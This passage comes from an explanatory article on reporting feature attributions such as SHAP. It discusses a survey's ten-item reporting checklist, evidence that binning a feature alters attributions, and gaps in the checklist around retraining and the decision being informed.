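Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods explain the same output and the same features before treating a disagreement between them as real. They then suggest comparing the methods' value functions and baselines, and measuring the error in each calculation. If the methods match on all of these and still disagree, the disagreement deserves its own explanation.

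### A checklist for reporting attributions

The same survey, published in July 2026, proposes that studies report ten items:

1. the model, how it was trained, and the output being explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display;
3. the baseline or reference distribution;
4. the value function, or the way the method perturbs inputs;
5. the path, or the method of sampling feature sets;
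6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty;
8. whether the attributions change when someone randomises the model or the data;
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability;
10. the known failures that could apply.

Sarpong and Commey propose this list, which is not an agreed standard. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) provides evidence for the second item with an experiment that held a classifier fixed and sorted one feature, age, into bins. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people in any condition, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in a SHAP attribution while their predicted class stayed the same.

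A completed checklist can easily mislead, as one of the survey's examples shows. The example describes TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model with 1,000 reference cases from the training data, and reports "exact computation; no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 cases, but if they are a sample, a different 1,000 would give different attributions. Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals measure this kind of error.

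The list also has two gaps. The ninth item covers stability when the input changes or the calculation is noisy, but no item covers whether the result holds after retraining, which anyone who publishes a ranking should report. The first three items are meant to specify the question, but none covers the decision the attribution will inform. A study could complete all ten items and still use marginal values to look for proxies, or use an average applicant as the baseline when advising someone on a pay rise.
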